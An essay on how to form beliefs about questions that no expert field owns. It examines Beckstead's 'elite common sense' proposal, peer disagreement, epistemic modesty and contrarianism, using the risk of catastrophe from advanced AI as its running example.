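# Deferring to well-informed generalists on questions that have no expert field

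## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Elite common sense is the way generally trustworthy people reason when they are trying to be accurate. The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the term in *Common sense as a prior* (2013), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He recommended using elite common sense as the starting point for one's own beliefs. His advice matters most for unowned questions, meaning those that no recognised body of experts is responsible for answering.

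Whether advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity is a question with no expert field. Computer scientists know how to build the systems, economists study how automation affects work, and political scientists study how states handle dangerous technology, but none of these professions is responsible for combining this knowledge to answer the question. Some people study AI risk full time, but how far to trust them is part of the dispute. Someone who wants a view can work through the arguments alone, but her biases and gaps in knowledge will affect her conclusion. Otherwise, she has to decide whose judgment to adopt.

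### What deferring involves

To defer is to adopt someone else's judgment, wholly or in part, in place of one's own. The person or group one defers to is the deference target. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), points out that a person can defer to an adviser's information, to her judgment, or to both. His example is a weather forecaster. If she has all the information her listener has and more, and handles it well, then when she gives a 60% chance of rain the listener should say 60% too. But suppose the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who knows nothing of this, puts the chance at 5%. Copying the 5% would throw away the most relevant fact in the case. The listener should work out what the forecaster would say if she knew about the seeding, and believe that. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru, and writes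 the rule as

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P is one's own probability function, P′ is the adviser's, and X is whatever one knows that the adviser does not. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, for example, her listener would rightly stop trusting her.

Most deference is partial, and the case philosophers discuss most is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone about as likely as you to be right on the question. Elga's test for peerhood is to imagine, before working on the question, that you and the other person will disagree. If you think each of you is equally likely to be mistaken, you count the other person as a peer. The answer can change with the subject, so a friend may be your peer at arithmetic but less likely than you to be right about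 euthanasia.

Someone who defers has two opinions on the same question. Her impression is how likely the claim looks on her own reading of the evidence. Her all-things-considered credence is how likely she thinks it is after also considering what other people think. A reader of the arguments about AI might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% on her own reading but settle on 5% because she knows how many sensible people disagree. Michael Aird specifies in *Independent impressions* (2021) that an impression may draw on other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not on the mere fact that they hold their beliefs. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a 2008 blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before factoring in everyone else's. The distinction is less sharp than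 it looks. When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that people report the two opinions separately, the economist Robin Hanson asked which one should include something looked up in an encyclopedia.

### Beckstead's recommendation

Beckstead's main recommendation is to believe what one thinks a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. The first condition matters because the coalition's present opinion may rest on less information than one has, so copying it would repeat the cloud-seeder's mistake. The second matters because people often hold views for reasons other than accuracy. Beckstead thinks they try hard to be right about how to do their jobs and keep their families happy, but less hard about politics, religion and philosophy.

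Beckstead breaks the procedure into three steps. The first is to find out what trustworthy people believe about the issue, judging trustworthiness by clear indicators that many others would accept, such as academic or business success. People often have an instinctive sense of what others think, but he warns of the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. The second step is to list the information and analysis one can bring to the issue. The third is to try to find out what the trustworthy group would make of that material, for instance by trying to convince some of them, and to adopt a similar perspective.

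On the question about AI, a person would first ask how seriously capable, well-informed people in many lines of work take the danger. She would then list what she knows that they probably don't, perhaps some experimental results or a particular argument about how machines acquire goals. Finally, she would ask whether these people would move towards her view after considering all this with some care. If she expects they would, she may disagree with their present opinion and still be following Beckstead's advice. If she expects them to remain unconvinced, her own confidence in the argument does little to justify disagreeing with them.

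Beckstead concedes that elite common sense is often wrong, but says the question is how reliable it is compared with the person consulting it. Evidence that people reason badly about philosophy, for example, doesn't support a person's own philosophical hunches unless there is also evidence that this person reasons about philosophy better than others do.

Beckstead still wants people to think for themselves. He suggests that they keep separate track of their own impressions and of what elite common sense would make of their evidence, and let the second guide their decisions when the two conflict. He writes that many of the ideas ultimately derive from the thinking of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that he developed them, made them somewhat more precise and systematic, and discussed further considerations for and against them.

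### Two senses of "prior"

A prior is what one believes before a piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is what one believes after taking it into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule doesn't tell a person which priors to start from, a well-known gap that the economist Bryan Caplan described in a 2005 post on Econlib. Beckstead uses the opinions of the trustworthy coalition as the priors. Someone with no unusual information about a question should hold the coalition's opinions, and may come to disagree with them as she learns more.

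That is the more modest sense in which he calls elite common sense a prior. He also means it in a stronger sense. A complete prior probability distribution determines in advance what one should conclude from any possible body of evidence, so adopting the group's prior also means adopting their way of updating and using their standards to judge how much weight each new argument deserves.

An exchange in the comments under Beckstead's essay shows how much the difference can matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on AI risk, discussed whether quantum mechanics describes a single world or, as the many-worlds interpretation holds, a great many. He was willing to put the elite prior for a single world at about 40%, but his own arguments, including a quantitative version of Occam's razor, brought his estimate to less than 1%. That takes the odds from 2 to 3 down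 to less than 1 to 99, so the arguments must count against a single world by a factor of more than 66. Yudkowsky started from the elite prior but supplied this factor himself, whereas Beckstead's stronger sense requires one that the trustworthy group would endorse. Another commenter doubted that they would endorse it, because great physicists have thought about the question for nearly a century without reaching a consensus in favour of many worlds.

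The stronger sense probably matters more. The statistician Andrew Gelman commented on Caplan's post that people worry too much about priors, because a prior enters the calculation once while the likelihood enters again with every data point. Other commenters observed that nearly all starting points converge with enough data. On a question like AI catastrophe, there is little data and people argue mostly about what it means, so both the starting opinion and the way of updating will affect the conclusion.

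Beckstead says that nobody can write down the prior distribution of elite common sense or compute the updates. He regards the framework as mainly conceptual and suggests treating its output as that of one model among several.

### Earlier relatives

The idea of starting from respected opinion goes back at least to Aristotle. His *Topics* opens by promising a way to reason about any problem from generally accepted opinions, or *endoxa*. An opinion can qualify because it is held by everyone, by most people, or by the philosophers, whether all of them, most of them or "the most illustrious of them". Demonstration, by contrast, has to start from premises that are true and primary. In *Dialectic and Proof in Topics 1.2*, Charles George lists the uses Aristotle saw for reasoning from endoxa: training, casual conversation, raising difficulties on both sides of a scientific question and, apparently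 as an afterthought, dealing with the first principles of each science. Aristotle goes further in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the inquirer sets out how things appear, works through the puzzles, and then tries to vindicate all the reputable opinions or, failing that, most of them and the most authoritative. Frede, in *The Endoxon Mystique* (2012), warns against treating this as a method that covers virtually everything Aristotle did. Aristotle's inquirer sifts the opinions she collects by her own reasoning, whereas Beckstead wants the sifting itself to meet the group's standards.

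The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid meant something narrower by common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains that he used the term for a select set of self-evident judgments, such as the judgment that the things we distinctly perceive really exist. People believe these as soon as they understand them, and denying them is absurd as well as false. Critics accused Reid of presenting majority opinion as philosophy, and he replied that he was generalising about how nearly all human beings form beliefs. He held that on such matters "every man is a competent judge", so he had no need of an elite. Unowned questions are different because nobody finds their answers self-evident.

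Caplan borrows a piece of reasoning from Reid. If an argument leads validly from A to an absurd conclusion B, one can instead start from the falsity of B and infer that A is false. The better argument is the one with the more obvious premise. Many people treat arguments for AI catastrophe this way. Under Beckstead's proposal, this is legitimate if trustworthy people would still find the conclusion absurd after hearing the evidence, but one person's sense of absurdity is not enough.

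A closer relative is philosophical majoritarianism, which Hal Finney put forward in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. Finney held that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better and less biased guide to the truth than his own judgment, and that one should depart from it only for very strong reasons. To support this, he pictured the range of opinion as a bell curve, with the truth somewhat to one side of the peak. The people who would do worse by switching to the average are those already closer to the truth than the average is, and they all lie on the truth's side of the peak, so they make up less than half of the total. The argument is sound for a symmetrical curve, but it concerns people taken at random, and someone with good reason to think herself unusually well informed could accept it and keep her own view. Beckstead differs from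 Finney by looking to an elite instead of humanity as a whole, and by caring more about how people reason than about what they currently conclude. Unlike a majoritarian who polls only the elite, he therefore allows disagreement with the elite's average view whenever its members would be persuaded by one's evidence.

Of the ideas related to this proposal, the equal weight view of peer disagreement has the most developed philosophical defence. In Elga's formulation, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned before thinking the issue through, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. For a peer, that is usually 50%. To defend the view, Elga imagines two friends who judge a series of horse races by eye, each regarding the other as equally good at it. If one of them were entitled to be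 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after enough races she could conclude that she was a much better judge than her friend, without ever having learned who won. Elga finds this absurd, and the argument is hard to rebut.

The reference to circumstances deals with an obvious counterexample. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280. The first need not treat the two answers as equally likely, because she would have said before doing the sum that an answer she found insane was probably wrong. Other philosophers remain unconvinced, including Thomas Kelly, who objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010) that equal weight lets the distribution of opinion determine what is rational even when only one party has read the evidence correctly. On his Total Evidence View, the original evidence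 still counts alongside the fact of disagreement.

Beckstead offers his proposal as rough practical guidelines and is open to limiting its scope, so he can leave much of that dispute alone. His advice differs sharply from what people tend to take from the peer literature when they meet a very intelligent advocate of a highly unusual theory. They treat the advocate as a peer and move a good way towards his view. Beckstead thinks this is a mistake, because the advocate is only one of many intelligent people, most of whom reject the theory, and the modest response is to stay close to the majority's view.

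### Three grades of concern about AI

Whether trustworthy generalists share the concern about AI depends on which concern is meant. Someone may hold that the possibility of AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity deserves serious study. A stronger position is that such an outcome has a substantial probability. A third position, stronger in what it would require people to do, is that the danger calls for costly action now, such as slowing development or accepting heavy regulation.

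A person can hold one of these positions without holding the others. Someone who puts the probability at one in a thousand can still want more research because the stakes are so high. Someone else may think the danger is substantial but oppose every proposed measure because she expects it to fail or make things worse. Support for costly action also depends on people's values and on how much the measures cost, so people who agree about the probability may still disagree about whether to act. Counting public figures who say only that the risk is worth studying as believers in probable catastrophe overstates elite support, while assuming that opponents of regulation see no danger understates it.

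The grade also affects how strong an endorsement is as evidence. Beckstead expects people to try harder to be accurate when being wrong would hurt them in the near term. A busy person risks almost nothing by agreeing that a subject deserves study, and she may do it out of politeness. Support for measures that would hurt her own company or party is better evidence that she has thought the matter through.

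## What to do when no experts own the question

Anyone who wants to follow Beckstead's advice about AI catastrophe should first check that no experts own the question. If some profession had a good record of answering it, generally trustworthy people would say to listen to that profession, as they do about medicine. A field can also own a question only partly. Beckstead suggests in *Common sense as a prior* that elite common sense defers to physicists, biologists and doctors on their own subjects, gives partial weight to economists and psychologists, and gives less to sociologists and philosophers. Generalists' opinions matter more when the supposed experts are weaker, and most when there are no plausible experts.

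### Checking whether a question is unowned

The simplest sign that no experts own a question is that no job or credential qualifies a person to answer it. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) reports this about the question of when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky's organisation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had split the question into narrower ones, most of which fell within existing fields. AI researchers and neuroscientists can compare AI models with brains, growth economists can judge how likely explosive economic growth is, and historians can say how much people overhyped AI in the past. But nobody's profession was to combine the answers, which is also the case for AI catastrophe.

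Karnofsky doubts that the combined question of forecasting transformative AI suits an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and constituents interact, and mostly leave election forecasts to modellers. Economists explain recessions, while traders bet on prices. Forecasting transformative AI seems to him closer to what modellers and traders do. If he is right, the lack of a field is weak evidence that the question is silly or unanswerable, because universities would probably neglect such a question anyway.

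An unowned question is harder to recognise when a neighbouring field appears to own it. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether there will soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The answer depended on physics, although the question sounds like one for explosives experts. Lewis suggests checking whether the two groups have talked and, if so, which one changed its mind. One can also look for a third party with access to both groups, such as the American and German governments, which sided with the physicists.

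On AI catastrophe, the neighbouring field is AI research. In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser had the impression that AI researchers knew a great deal about current methods but usually hadn't thought or read much about AI's long-term effects. Karnofsky compares relying on them alone to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. Both impressions are several years old, and AI researchers may have thought more about the subject since.

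Some people do study the long-term effects of AI directly. Muehlhauser uses the term "scholastic experts" for people who know the usual arguments and evidence on a question but have never shown that they answer such questions more accurately than others. He thought the most plausible experts on the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a human) were scholastic experts, and he included himself. As far as he knew, they had no unusually good record of predicting long-term AI outcomes, or even short-term events in politics and technology. None of them was a superforecaster, someone selected for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments.

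Agreement among scholastic experts can also be misleading because people tend to specialise in subjects that fit what they already believe. Muehlhauser notes that most people who specialise in arguments about God's existence are theists, but nearly all of them were theists before they learned the arguments. Similarly, somebody who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to build a career on it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay extended the point to specialists in the dangers of AI. Another objected that nobody brings up children to fear AI, so people have to hear some of the argument before they can believe it. The selection is probably weaker than in religion, but somebody who finds the basic argument foolish will still rarely spend years on the details.

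A group owns a question if its members study that specific question and have shown that they answer questions of that kind better than outsiders do. People can abuse this test by calling a question unowned to escape experts who disagree with them. Lewis and Habryka (2018), in a public discussion of when to defer, worry about people gerrymandering the class of experts to get the answer they wanted. It helps to apply the test before looking at what each group believes.

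Sometimes a question has experts, but they don't share what they think. In a comment on Beckstead's essay, Wei Dai described BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. Several film studios preferred Blu-ray to its rival because of BD+, which one analyst expected to withstand attack for ten years. Someone broke it about a month after the first protected discs came out. Dai thought that most professional cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but that consultants had little reason to tell their clients so. Beckstead answered that executives who cannot learn what the specialists think can still test their plans on a broad range of smart people, though they should be extremely modest about the result. Dai replied that those people would probably have recommended hiring expert consultants, which the executives had already done.

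### Consulting people who have not studied the question

Beckstead recommends the same procedure for questions that have no experts as for other questions, but following it matters more because no specialists can correct a mistake. He has often seen people treat the lack of an accepted answer as permission to believe what they like. He mentions non-experts with confident, detailed and unusual opinions about the foundations of ethics, libertarianism and the best methods of taxation. When he challenges them, they usually say that people are bad at thinking about the subject, but they rarely explain why they are exceptions.

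Lewis defends a stronger form of modesty, in which one's own impression should count for no more than that of any other equally reliable person. When a question has no experts of its own, he suggests comparing one's answer with the views of more distant experts. Lewis, a former doctor, once estimated how much death and disability a doctor prevents over a career. Almost nobody else had looked into this, so he may have been the world's leading expert on it. The more distant experts he consulted agreed that medical practice had played only a minor part in improving human health, and his estimate was consistent with their view.

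Because Lewis had no peers to consult, he also asked himself whether many people at least as reasonable as he was would agree with him if they examined the problem. He realised that an expert could probably have applied his statistical methods better, and that reasonable people often distrust those methods in other areas. So he became less confident in his answer.

A weakness of simulating peers is that the person doing it supplies their opinions. Somebody impressed by an argument about AI will easily imagine that other sensible people would be impressed too. Lewis's exercise worked because he knew how people had actually reacted to similar methods elsewhere. A person thinking about AI could similarly ask how careful people have responded to other long chains of reasoning about technologies that did not yet exist.

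For questions like Karnofsky's, where most of the parts belong to specialists, another of Lewis's suggestions is more practical: to work out for oneself which considerations bear on the question and how they connect, then defer to others on how much weight each deserves. His example is space travel. Astronomers who thought it infeasible agreed with the rocket pioneers about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no expertise in whether a rocket could produce it. Someone who had separated the two issues would have known to ask the rocket scientists about the second. The risk is that she will leave out an important consideration, and no specialist will be in a position to notice.

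Lewis admits that all of this can fail when an area is so divided and biased that even people with good judgment and knowledge of the subject do not tend towards the truth. His "counsel of despair" for such cases is that one has no grounds for expecting to do better alone.

### Relying on one's own judgment

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a starting point and proposes deciding whether to trust a part of society by looking at its incentives. He would never second-guess the short-term price of a heavily traded share relative to other shares, because anyone who spots a systematic error there can make a lot of money by trading on it, which corrects the error. But he was willing to second-guess the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its governors received no bonus when the economy grew,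 and no outsider could profit by correcting their policy, so a costly mistake could last for years.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to questions nobody seems to have studied. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters. A small lightbox had not helped her, but sunlight in Chile had. He could find no published study of much brighter indoor lighting. He didn't trust medical research to have tried everything obvious, so he didn't conclude that the idea must have a fatal flaw. He calls that inference "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence": if a fence were a good idea here, someone would have built one. He spent about $600 on 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

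Before 2015, he recalls, researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into making sure its goals would remain safe as it improved. One could have inferred that there was no useful safety work to do. On Yudkowsky's approach, the strength of this inference depends on how much incentive academics had to look for such work. If universities and journals gave them little reason to look, the lack of safety research is very weak evidence that there was nothing useful to find.

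Yudkowsky puts several limits on his own method in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*. He warns that people looking for broken institutions can always invent an explanation of why one is broken, so they should check the explanation against the facts. He also thinks it far easier to pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts than to make an original contribution. For example, the economist Scott Sumner persuaded him of a better policy for the Bank of Japan; he did not work it out himself. He suggests that people should expect to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, and only after years of effort. He also advises betting on one's opinions, and himself lost $25 betting that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

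These limits matter more on a question with no established experts than on the questions Yudkowsky uses as examples. A person must either pick among scholastic experts who have no record of accuracy or attempt original work, which Yudkowsky expects to succeed only rarely. She also gets little feedback, because nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in time to learn from it, whereas Yudkowsky could test his light bulbs in a single winter.

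Even the example of Japan is weaker than it first appeared. Yudkowsky reported that the Bank of Japan changed course under new leadership and that real growth of 2.3% followed immediately. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes his account and argues that the error undermines a key point of the book. On one reading of that criticism, the bank never carried out the policy he favoured, which would leave his judgment untested.

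Lewis objects more generally that people admired as correct contrarians seem to him like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. If so, a good contrarian's opinion is a reason to investigate a claim but not yet to believe it. Yudkowsky does not recommend boldness as a general policy either. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either to correct a real fault are liable to overcorrect.

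Muehlhauser's practice falls between these positions. He believed that the long-run effects of AGI would most likely be extremely bad, and he wanted to know whether this made him a contrarian. In such cases, he asks whether there is a fairly obvious and relatively trustworthy group of experts on the issue. If there is, he compares his view with theirs. If there isn't, he more or less gives up on deciding whether his view is contrarian, stays very uncertain, and combines several models of the question. These might include his own reading of the arguments and the opinions of AI researchers or generalists.

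The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a person's own reading gives a 30% chance of catastrophe and she thinks generalists would say 1%. A simple weighted average comes to about 27% if she gives her own reading nine-tenths of the weight, and about 4% if she gives it one-tenth. Combining models stops her from relying entirely on one source, but she still has to decide how much to trust herself.

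### What an unexamined opinion is worth

If nobody has studied a question, generalists haven't either, so deferring to them may mean adopting a default that none of them has examined. How much this matters depends on whether they have no view, have dismissed the idea without thinking about it, or have considered it and reached a conclusion.

In his comment on the BD+ case, Dai suggested that the executives should have asked whether their consultants would tell them that the system was easy to break, if it was. If they would have read the same reassuring report either way, the report was almost no evidence that the system was secure (in Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

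Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person starts with a 10% probability that the danger from AI is serious. She learns that a group of generalists has dismissed the idea without looking into it, and she thinks they would have done so 90% of the time if it were false and 80% if it were true. Her probability should fall only to about 9%. If they had instead studied the arguments carefully before rejecting them, and people like them reject false warnings 80% of the time and true ones 20%, her probability should fall to less than 3%.

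When generalists have no view about a danger, their silence should not change someone's estimate of it, unless they would probably have spoken up had the danger been real. Silence is easily mistaken for a low estimate. It is also common to mistake a definite opinion for the lack of one, because people who say they are suspending judgment often act as if they had made up their minds. Beckstead discusses people who say they don't know whether better education or government today would improve the distant future, but who make decisions as if the expected effect were close to zero. He regards that assumption as a strong and precise claim that departs from common sense. Similarly, somebody may say she has no idea how dangerous AI is and then plan as if the risk were negligible. Her inaction doesn't prove she believes this, though, because she may think nothing useful can be done.

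A reflex dismissal deserves some weight, because people usually base it on experience with similar claims. Karnofsky sympathizes with people who react this way to the claim that this could be the most important century in history. The claim sounds too wild and resembles self-delusion, and the people discussing it are few and much alike. Those are sensible reasons to start with a low probability, but they concern the type of claim and the people making it, not whether the particular arguments are sound. A thousand people who dismiss the idea for the same reason provide little more evidence than one. Someone who already started with a low probability because so many predictions of doom have failed should not lower it again on learning that others had the same thought.

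In an email that Muehlhauser quotes, Karnofsky finds it worrying if most smart people think he is "bonkers" about something, and less worrying if they merely think he is wrong. This makes sense for most subjects, since smart people usually react that strongly only to claims that conflict with things they know well. Their reaction is a less reliable guide to claims about unprecedented technology, which can sound absurd whether or not they are true.

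A considered view deserves the most weight, whatever its conclusion. A view is considered if the person holding it knows the main arguments, was trying to be accurate, and could have reached the opposite conclusion without much embarrassment. Few generalists will meet this standard on a question that has no field, so most people in a survey of elite opinion may have no stated view or only a reflexive one.

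Beckstead's proposal can still partly work despite this problem, because he cares more about how trustworthy people reason than about what they currently think. A judge or an executive who has never considered AI risk has still evaluated many alarming forecasts and confident experts, and has learned whether some of them were right. That experience has tested her standards to some degree, though not her opinion about AI. But Beckstead himself says people try hardest to be accurate when mistakes would soon hurt them. It is unclear how well habits formed under those conditions work on a problem where the feedback may never come.

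### "How are you better?"

Beckstead's comparative test still applies when generalists turn out to be unreliable. He imagines learning from the 2008 financial crisis that people are much worse at pricing derivatives than he had believed. This would give him no reason to trust his own prices unless he also had reason to think he was less prone to the error than everyone else in the market.

Lewis puts the same challenge as a question, "How are you better?", and describes several ways people fail to answer it. Some point to a bias that affects them as much as the experts. Others show that the experts lack one advantage, such as a good record of prediction, but overlook the advantages the experts still have. Even a group whose views really are distorted may be more reliable than its critics. Drug companies want favourable results, for instance, but these are easier to get when the drug works.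 And a critic who discredits one group may still be less reliable than another group. If professional philosophers turned out to be hopeless on consciousness, she would still have to consider the views of intelligent outsiders who had thought about it a great deal.

Generalists may ignore the danger of AI because they cannot imagine the world changing very much, but people who read about AI catastrophe for pleasure may be biased in the other direction because they like dramatic stories. Someone in the second group who points out the generalists' bias has not shown that her own is smaller.

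Someone who has studied a question has more reason to trust her own view when the question has no expert field. A student who thinks an introductory economics course has refuted the case for the minimum wage is disagreeing with economists who know the same argument and much more. A person who has spent six months on the case for AI risk may be disagreeing with generalists who have not spent an hour on it. Her extra knowledge gives her an advantage over people who have no view or who dismissed the idea by reflex, but not over those who studied the case and remained unconvinced.

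The value of her six months of study depends on whether study makes people more accurate on this kind of question, and scholastic experts have not shown that it does. She may mostly have read authors who already agreed with her. It may also turn out that neither she nor the generalists deserve much trust. In that case, being slightly more reliable than they are would not justify a confident opinion, and Muehlhauser's wide uncertainty would suit her better.

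### Acting before a field exists

People who are unsure what to believe still have to decide what to do, and Karnofsky is mainly concerned with that decision. In 2021, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He agreed that the people discussing the subject were too few and too alike, but he disagreed with sceptics who wanted to wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts had reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

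One of his reasons is that there may not be time to wait for a field to develop. He asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. Waiting decades for the science before cutting emissions would have been a very bad idea. He also thinks that anyone who ignores every claim without a robust consensus behind it will never be early to notice something important. He accepts some risk of deluding himself in order to do the right thing when it matters most.

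Both arguments would apply to any sufficiently alarming claim, so they work only if there is an independent reason to take this one seriously. A person who acted on every warning that might be urgent would spend most of her effort on false alarms. Karnofsky partly guards against this by asking people to first investigate as far as is practical for them. He addresses his argument to those who have done so and whose only remaining objections are the lack of consensus and a general fear of fooling themselves.

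Karnofsky's other reason for not waiting is that taking the hypothesis seriously may be the best way to find out if it is wrong. He and his colleagues first described their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. So they wrote detailed technical reports and commissioned outside experts to criticise them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent critique, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports behind his forecasts. According to Karnofsky, some reviewers disagreed significantly, but none of their objections seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

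This is a much stronger reason to study the danger than to take costly measures against it, since research costs far less than slowing a whole industry. The reviews also covered separate parts of the case, and no profession was in a position to review the overall conclusion. For example, machine learning researchers read the report on the cost of training a brain-sized model, and economists read the one on explosive growth.

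## Choosing who counts as a trustworthy generalist

Since no profession can review the whole case for AI catastrophe, someone following Beckstead's advice has to choose which generalists to consult. A generalist has a record of good judgment across many subjects but does not specialize in the one at issue. Capable people disagree about most open questions, so it is easy to pick the ones who share one's opinion without noticing.

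### Beckstead's indicators and candidate groups

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead suggests several indicators of general trustworthiness: IQ, business success, academic success, respected scientific or intellectual achievements, wide acceptance as an intellectual authority, and success in any fiercely competitive area that rewards accurate predictions and good decisions. He is less committed to this list than to the general idea that the indicators should be clear and widely accepted.

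His reason is that the people who most impress us often resemble us. An academic who reasons in long explicit arguments tends to admire others who do the same, and they probably share her blind spots. Some biases affect nearly everyone, and no choice of group will remove them. Others come from a person's family, profession, party or church, and may cancel out in a group of people from different backgrounds. Selecting people by indicators that many kinds of people accept is more likely to produce such a group than selecting those whom one person admires.

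Beckstead applied this warning to his own readers on LessWrong and to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He thought both groups chose their sources more reflectively than most people, and chose fairly well. But the people most attracted to a community are the most likely to share its biases. He suspected that trustworthy outsiders would take both communities more seriously if they knew more about them, but not enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' more unusual views. So a LessWrong reader who asks the cleverest people she knows there about AI is not yet following his advice.

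Other things being equal, Beckstead prefers a group that is larger, more trustworthy and chosen by clearer indicators, and whose opinions he has some way of knowing. These aims conflict. He considers the 20 people he judges to be the smartest he has ever met. They would be pretty trustworthy, and he would have a reasonable sense of what they thought. But 20 is probably too few, they would probably share his biases, and he would miss some of the most trustworthy people alive.

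Beckstead could instead take the ten most-cited people in each of ten credible academic disciplines, 100 of the most respected people in business, and 100 heads of state. This group would be varied, and many other people would accept the standards used to choose it. However, he hadn't had enough contact with such people to know what they would think about most issues. Outsiders know a head of state mostly through speeches, which have purposes other than accuracy, but they can question a friend over dinner. The less someone knows about a group's members, the more she has to guess what they think, and her guesses will tend to resemble her own opinions.

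As a rough compromise for his readers, Beckstead recommends using the top 10% of people with Ivy-League-equivalent educations and giving some extra weight to more accomplished people whose thinking the reader understands. Many of his readers would know a few people like this. He notes that he had no such education himself, at least as an undergraduate. He doesn't explain how to identify the top tenth, so the reader presumably must use the other indicators.

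Beckstead thinks the exact choice usually matters little, because most people would defer to others who are more trustworthy. If business leaders and Ivy League graduates would both defer to physicists about a physics question, it doesn't matter which group one consults. He compares this to PageRank, a Google algorithm for ranking web pages that treats each link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes. The comparison works less well for AI catastrophe, because one generalist might defer to AI researchers, another to economists and another to whoever runs the largest AI company.

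### The Blu-ray case and "No True Elite"

Wei Dai's example of BD+, the Blu-ray copy protection that someone broke about a month after the discs came out, led to a long argument about who counts as a trustworthy generalist. As Dai understood it, the Blu-ray consortium had paid a reputable cryptography consultancy several million dollars for the system, presumably after checking with other consultants. He guessed at why nobody had warned the consortium. The consultancy had a system to sell and may also have been overconfident. The independent consultants probably couldn't break BD+ themselves, because perhaps only a handful of people in the world had the right sub-specialism. They would have been embarrassed to say that it was probably easy to break but that they couldn't do it, so they reported only that they couldn't.

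Dai was reconstructing events from what he had read. Another commenter was fairly sure that the executives had heard the warnings and had either discounted them or had incentives to ignore them. But in Dai's account, the executives consulted the obvious elite and got a misleading answer. He concluded that people should use whatever elite opinion they can obtain as evidence to update some other prior, not as the prior itself. He also saw a danger that biased people would find it too easy to explain away elite opinion.

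Dai had taken "elite" to mean elite experts. Beckstead replied that he meant people who are trustworthy in general, and that the cryptographers' opinions would not become part of elite common sense until other people could find out what they were. He thought the executives should have used the reasoning standards of the best Ivy League graduates. Very few of those graduates are cryptographers, but the group would probably have deferred to the cryptographers if it had known their opinions. Beckstead accepted that his procedure might have given the wrong answer in this case.

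Yudkowsky thought this was somewhat like arguing "No True Elite", his adaptation of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a claim about Scotsmen by declaring that any counterexample isn't a real Scotsman. It seemed to him that Beckstead had replaced the best-trained specialists with a broad group of smart people only after learning that the specialists' advice had failed. He pointed out that one could always work out the correct answer first and then pick an elite that gives it.

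Yudkowsky worried about how people would apply such a flexible rule to the next case. For example, he might ask for opinions about AI risk only from physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He accepts that interpretation himself and considers this an obvious adjustment to try, but somebody else could accuse him of choosing gullible physicists. He would rather say openly that the rule is to make one's best guess about who the elites are and how far to trust them on the question, use their opinion as a prior, and then update. Everyone would then understand that the choice of elite is open to dispute.

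On copy protection, Yudkowsky's best guess would have been to ask Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer. If Schneier didn't answer, Yudkowsky would have asked his own father to name a cryptographer who was a trusted family friend. If he could follow the technical arguments and one side's arguments seemed much stronger, he would have taken that side however distinguished its opponents were, as long as some elites on that side also found the matter obvious. That condition excludes very little, because most positions with any following have a few distinguished supporters who find them obvious. Yudkowsky also said that if academic experiments conflicted with the findings of people who experiment on themselves, he would believe the self-experimenters. He may be right, but few outsiders would accept this choice, and they could not easily tell it from favouritism.

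Beckstead answered that selecting many-worlds physicists would break his rules, because many people would not accept belief in many worlds as a sign of trustworthiness. He added that people should choose their indicators in advance and not change them to reach the conclusion they want. He had already described the group as generally trustworthy people in his original essay, before Dai raised the BD+ case, so the charge that he changed his rule afterwards seems mistaken.

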